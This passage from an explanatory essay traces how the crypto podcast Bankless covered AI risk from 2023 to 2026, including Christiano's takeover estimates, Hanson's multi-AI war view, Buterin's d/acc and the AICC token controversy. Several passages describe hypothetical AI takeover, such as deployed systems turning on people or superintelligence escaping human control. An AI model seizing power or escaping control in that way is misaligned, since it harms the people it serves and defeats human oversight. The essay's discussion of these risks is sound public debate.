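Near the end of the interview, Adams compared himself and Hoffman to patients with a terminal diagnosis and asked which other doctors they should consult. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the person who disagreed with him and had a coherent technical view. He also suggested the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, who he thought would explain things well. His other suggestion was Robin Hanson, whom he had debated about AI years before in a well-known exchange. The hosts interviewed Hanson and Christiano in April.

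Bankless released the Hanson episode on 15 April. In their old debate, Yudkowsky thought one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected many projects to advance together, each borrowing from the others. On the podcast, Hanson argued that a civil war between several AIs was more likely than domination by one, and that regulating AI was a greater threat than AI itself.

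Adams had asked Yudkowsky why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones, a question he said came from "the 10-year-old in me". Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to make a good AI, and that the first very powerful one will kill everybody before anyone works it out. If Hanson is right, an AI with equally strong rivals couldn't take over so easily. But those rivals need not care about people, and a war between them could be very bad for anyone caught in it. Bankless also raised the possibility that people might end up as the AIs' pets.

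In podcast apps, the Hanson episode was titled *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. This was a stronger claim than Hoffman's summary of Hanson's view, "possible… still not probable". The segment labeled "Many AIs" lasts about four minutes. The discussion of aliens lasts more than 20, partly because Yudkowsky had recommended Hanson's explanation of why we haven't seen any.

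Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) followed a week later, and in it the hosts asked how big, how hard and how solvable the problem was. Paying subscribers got the episode first, and everyone else got it the following Monday.

Christiano gave two figures that are easy to confuse, and Bove (2023) quoted both for Fortune in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10–20%. That estimate excluded takeovers that most people survive and deaths from other causes, and it wasn't an estimate of complete extinction. He also said that the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level might be closer to 50-50. Soon afterwards he set out his estimates on LessWrong, using "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labor obsolete.

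| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The podcast's 10–20% seems to correspond to the 11%, and its 50-50 to the 46%. Christiano said his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. He thought people had a reasonable chance of surviving a takeover because AIs might care about them a little. Yudkowsky had told listeners that getting an AI to care a little would be as hard as getting it to care fully.

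Fortune put the 10–20% figure in its headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which picked up the story from Business Insider, used the 50% figure and called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although Yudkowsky credited him with inventing the training method behind it. Hoffman told subscribers only about the 10–20% figure, which he described as the chance of misalignment leading to a "catastrophic outcome".

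The lower figure was not new either. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had listed it on 13 March, alongside more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Bankless brought the figure to people who didn't read blogs about alignment, and to reporters who could quote Christiano saying it.

He also expected a less abrupt transformation than Yudkowsky did, and thought that if AI killed people, it would most likely do so after they had "deployed a lot of AI everywhere" and the systems turned on them. Bankless used this passage for the artwork of the episode's collectible, while announcing that the hosts were "on a mission to calm our fears on AI". This time 10% of the proceeds went to BanklessDAO instead of MIRI.

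Christiano still distinguished between losing control and dying when he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios reported that he publicly said he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happened.

### Why the format worked

Why these interviews worked is partly guesswork, but their length clearly helped. When Yudkowsky asked whether there was a time limit, Adams told him the episode could run as long as it needed to. Yudkowsky then spent several minutes on how he had lost hope in 2015, a passage that a producer with a fixed slot would probably have cut.

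The hosts' ignorance of AI also helped, because Adams asked a newcomer's questions that an expert might have been too embarrassed to ask. But neither host could tell a strong answer from a weak one. Listeners to the February episode heard Yudkowsky's case with very little expert pushback, and nearly two months passed before Hanson offered some.

Crypto listeners had spent years being told their own ideas were crazy, so they were probably also more patient than most with another idea that sounded that way. Many of them knew about Moloch, and they were used to systems that thieves attack constantly. Yudkowsky drew on that experience when he compared AI companies to programmers who think a password file makes a system secure. He wanted people who break cryptography to try breaking AI.

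Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to computer security would have sounded like common sense to someone who had lost coins to a hacker, and that familiarity may have made him more persuasive than he should have been. Pope argued that computer security is a poor guide to AI because no attacker is looking for holes in a model during training, and because it is usually clear when someone has broken a security system but much less clear when alignment has failed.

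## What did Bankless do with AI after 2023?

At the end of November 2023, Vitalik Buterin published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that gave people in crypto who worried about AI something to build. Fortune (2023) reported that it was a response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Bankless Ventures backer who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible.

The essay led Bankless' newsletter for 2 December, *Vitalik's AI Manifesto* (2023). Buterin put the probability of existential doom at 0.1, the bottom of the range Christiano had given on the podcast in April and twice Pope's figure, though the three men weren't all estimating the same thing. The newsletter team reported the number but reduced Buterin's remedy to the vague phrase "directed, mindful development".

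### Buterin's middle position

Buterin called his remedy d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though he said the d could also stand for decentralized or differential. The idea is to speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Vaccines are one example, because they work against both natural and engineered diseases and are hard to turn into weapons. Encryption is another, because anyone can encrypt a file in a moment, and breaking good encryption takes longer than an attacker has.

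Unchained presented d/acc as an answer to two camps. Effective accelerationists want AI to develop without restrictions, while many effective altruists want governments or careful companies to slow it down. Buterin complained that both had "far too many plans to save the world" that rely on a small group holding enormous power and using it wisely.

Bankless listeners already distrusted concentrated power, so this position was comfortable for them. It also offered an answer to Adams's question, near the end of the Yudkowsky interview, about what a worried listener should do.

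But d/acc works best if AI improves gradually enough for the defenses to keep up. Vaccines and encryption seem unlikely to do more against a superintelligence than perhaps delay it. Some tools also help attackers as well as defenders. For example, attackers might run a program that finds security holes before defenders do. Buterin's plan therefore appeals mostly to people who already doubt that one AI will suddenly overpower everyone.

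Hoffman and Adams also hosted a debate on effective altruism and effective accelerationism with the crypto investor Haseeb Qureshi and the podcaster Erik Torenberg. Torenberg's own show later re-released it, and the Audible description presented the choice as cautious regulation or aggressive development with minimal oversight. Unlike the February interview, the debate had a guest who was there to disagree.

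Bankless also covered AI as an investment. Twelve days after the newsletter on Buterin's essay, Peaster and Inabinet (2023), in *Do AI and Crypto Mix?*, told readers that "AI Coins" were still attracting investors and offered to go through the sector's four main opportunities. They also asked how much AI and crypto had to do with each other.

### Agents with wallets

By late 2024 the fashionable AI coins were tokens tied to AI agents, programs built on language models that act on their own, for instance by posting online or trading. Adams and Ejaaz Ahamadeen interviewed Jansen Teng, a co-founder of Virtuals, a platform for launching such agents, in Bankless' *Society of AI Agents* (24 December 2024). Virtuals had launched more than 11,000 agents and collected over $35 million in fees. People were paying to use the platform, but that doesn't mean the agents did anything useful.

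Bankless advertised the episode as a discussion of a "digital nation" in which agents hold their own wallets, make deals with each other and hire humans. The 2024 episode notes presented an AI with money to spend as a business opportunity, whereas in 2023 the hosts had planned to ask Yudkowsky whether AIs could turn crypto against people.

The change isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the agents of 2024 were weak, and someone can think they are harmless while fearing much more capable ones. But the payment system would still be there when more capable agents arrived, so the old question still applied.

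Bankless also had a regular AI news show, the AI Rollup. Bankless' *AI ROLLUP #15* (2025), released on 13 March, covered the Chinese agent Manus, a small but powerful model from Alibaba, coding agents, and Microsoft's changing relationship with OpenAI. The show's AI coverage was by then turning into ordinary technology news, and only the episode's fifth topic, the effect of agents like Grok on crypto markets, had much to do with crypto.

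### The AICC sale

Ahamadeen also co-founded Aiccelerate, a DAO that planned to invest in projects combining crypto and AI. It launched its token, AICC, in January 2025. Aranovich and Tikta write in *AInsider Sales* that the project had raised $175,000 in a presale and that the market soon valued it at $150 million, more than 850 times as much.

Hoffman and Adams had each put in 5 SOL (Solana's coin), worth about $950, and received 9 million tokens. Bankless Ventures put in 2 SOL and received 3.64 million. At the peak price of about $0.30, each founder's tokens were worth $2.7 million on paper, though selling that many would have driven the price down.

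The fund sold 300,000 AICC tokens for about $65,300 soon after trading opened, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great. It had paid roughly $31 for them at the presale price. Within days, AICC had fallen more than three quarters from its high.

Critics accused the hosts of promoting a token and then dumping it on their listeners. Some coverage was unclear about who had sold. Web3 Is Going Just Great first blamed the hosts for selling, then described a sale by the fund. The best evidence is in Protos' *Bankless on defensive after dumping Solana AI coin on day one*, which drew on a public dashboard of the investors' holdings. Adams still had all his tokens at the address where he had received them, and Hoffman had moved his to another address, where they remained. The complaint that the founders had sold their personal tokens was therefore wrong.

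The complaint about promotion was more justified. ChainCatcher's *AICC drops over 75% in 3 days* listed both Bankless founders as "outreach advisors" to the project, and Bankless had invited the project's co-founder onto a podcast that Protos described as usually exclusive to Ethereum. Keeping their tokens didn't remove the founders' conflict of interest either, because they still had a reason to promote the project.

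Hoffman admitted the mistake and said the fund had bought the tokens back. He said it was also discussing a schedule to limit its future sales of tokens the hosts had promoted. Adams said that Lakoff, their partner in the fund, "did not have context" and had treated AICC like a meme coin, a token people trade mostly as a joke. He also blamed the project for letting early investors sell immediately. Some onlookers agreed, but two advisers to the project could have asked for a waiting period before the launch.

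The fund had sold at about $0.22 and bought back at much lower prices, so the repurchase left it with slightly more AICC than it started with. A listener who bought at $0.22 and held had lost about two thirds of the money by the time Protos reported a price of $0.07. Ahamadeen said the team had been "swept up in excitement" and promised to give away some of his own tokens and receive the rest gradually.

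### Limitless

Four months later, Ahamadeen was co-hosting Limitless, a Bankless podcast about AI and other new technology. The show released its two-minute opening episode on 8 May 2025. Its main host is Josh Kale, an audio producer at Bankless, who announced it in Bankless' *Introducing Limitless*.

Kale wanted a separate feed for "AI pioneers" because the AI episodes had been going to "our crypto-native listeners". He mentioned the Yudkowsky conversations as an early part of the company's AI coverage. The split made sense for people who subscribed for Ethereum news. But the 2023 interview had mattered because thousands of people who came for crypto heard about extinction without looking for it, and the split took that away.

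The thesis of Limitless is that "knowledge is the ultimate bottleneck on progress". Kale wrote that once AI makes knowledge abundant, the effects will multiply so fast that people will struggle to comprehend them, and offered listeners "a first-class seat" to watch. Yudkowsky could accept most of that prediction, but he would add that people can't control changes they can't comprehend.

The thesis is also doubtful because knowing how to build something doesn't supply the materials or the power, and Limitless itself regularly covers shortages of both. In August 2025 it discussed a planned computing system that might use 2% of the world's electricity, and in January 2026 it released an episode on the scarcity of computer chips.

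Bankless's *Limitless Podcast*, a February 2026 description of the show, credits Hoffman with more than 20 of its first 120 or so episodes, mainly news roundups and special interviews. Adams had appeared in four. It also calls Limitless "a media vertical of Bankless". In late May, the notes to Limitless's *THIS WEEK IN AI* still linked to Bankless's investment disclosures, which suggests the company still owned the show then, though the link is weaker evidence than the February description.

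### What the episodes are about

Episode titles give a rough idea of how much of this coverage was about catastrophe. The summer 2025 sample below comes from My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Limitless*, and the winter sample comes from the show's own list of recent episodes, which includes 21 of the 26 episodes numbered 99 to 124.

| Limitless episodes | Titles counted | Products, companies, markets or security | Other subjects | Catastrophic risk |
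|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July to 27 August 2025 | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 December 2025 to 11 February 2026 | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

A stricter or looser reader would move a few of these. The "other" column includes an episode on Neuralink's plan to merge people with AI before it is too late, with a segment of about two minutes on the survival of civilization, and one on testing the morality of AIs in social games. Neither title is really about catastrophe. (The only "AI crisis" in either sample was the chip shortage.)

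Episode titles also don't show everything an episode covers. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came on in July 2025, about 11 minutes of the 90-minute conversation were about alignment and moral responsibility, and he put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60%. An early interview with the investor Shaun Maguire, which Hoffman hosted with Kale, had a segment called "Doom Scenarios" that lasted under seven minutes, according to the timestamps at My Podcast Data. Another early episode, listed in My Podcast Data's *Limitless*, returned to Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration for two minutes after a segment on the Unabomber.

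The treatment of the AI race had changed more than the choice of topics had. In February 2023, Adams called the race a giant Moloch trap. In August 2025, Limitless released "AI Arms Race: Can Elon's 550,000 GPU Monster Beat OpenAI's Stargate?", about rival data centers for building superintelligence. In the episode notes, the show looked forward to scientific breakthroughs and American jobs, and raised questions about energy, national security and who would win "the prize of godlike AI", but not about whether anyone could control it.

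That was Kale and Ahamadeen's episode, so it isn't evidence that Adams had changed his mind. But it went out under the Bankless name to people who may never have heard the earlier interviews.

The main Bankless feed is harder to compare because much of the AI material had moved elsewhere. Two of its news episodes illustrate the difference, though they are far too few for a count. The title of the March 2025 AI Rollup was about Chinese AI and a token linked to Grok. The title of the weekly crypto roundup for 20 February 2026 listed prediction markets, two Ethereum-related changes, a crypto bill and Harvard buying ether. Neither title mentioned catastrophic risk.

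Even so, the hosts' old question came up again in the February roundup, three years after Adams decided there was no point in asking it. According to StationLM's *ROLLUP* (2026), an automatic summary of the episode, the discussion included Conway, one of several projects that raised questions about giving autonomous AI agents access to crypto.

### The founders' own views

Adams stayed closer to the subject of Bankless's 2023 AI coverage than the rest of the company did. His page on the Limitless site includes a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI who forecasts that superintelligence will arrive quickly and be dangerous, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to spread more slowly, as other technologies have.

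Adams's other guests on the site include Jeremie and Edouard Harris, co-founders of Gladstone AI, who advise on national security. They discussed the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. The episode's title emphasizes the fear that the other side might win, whereas in 2023 the hosts had mostly feared that nobody would control what the winner built.

We can't tell from either episode how likely Adams now thinks extinction is. Hosts don't necessarily agree with their guests, and the 2023 interviews included people who thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong. Hoffman's views are even harder to infer from his programming, since someone with almost any opinion about the risk could run news roundups and interview investors. He was much more direct in his 2023 letter to subscribers.

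Since Adams stepped back in 2026, Bankless has been led by the founder whom Yudkowsky had shaken less.
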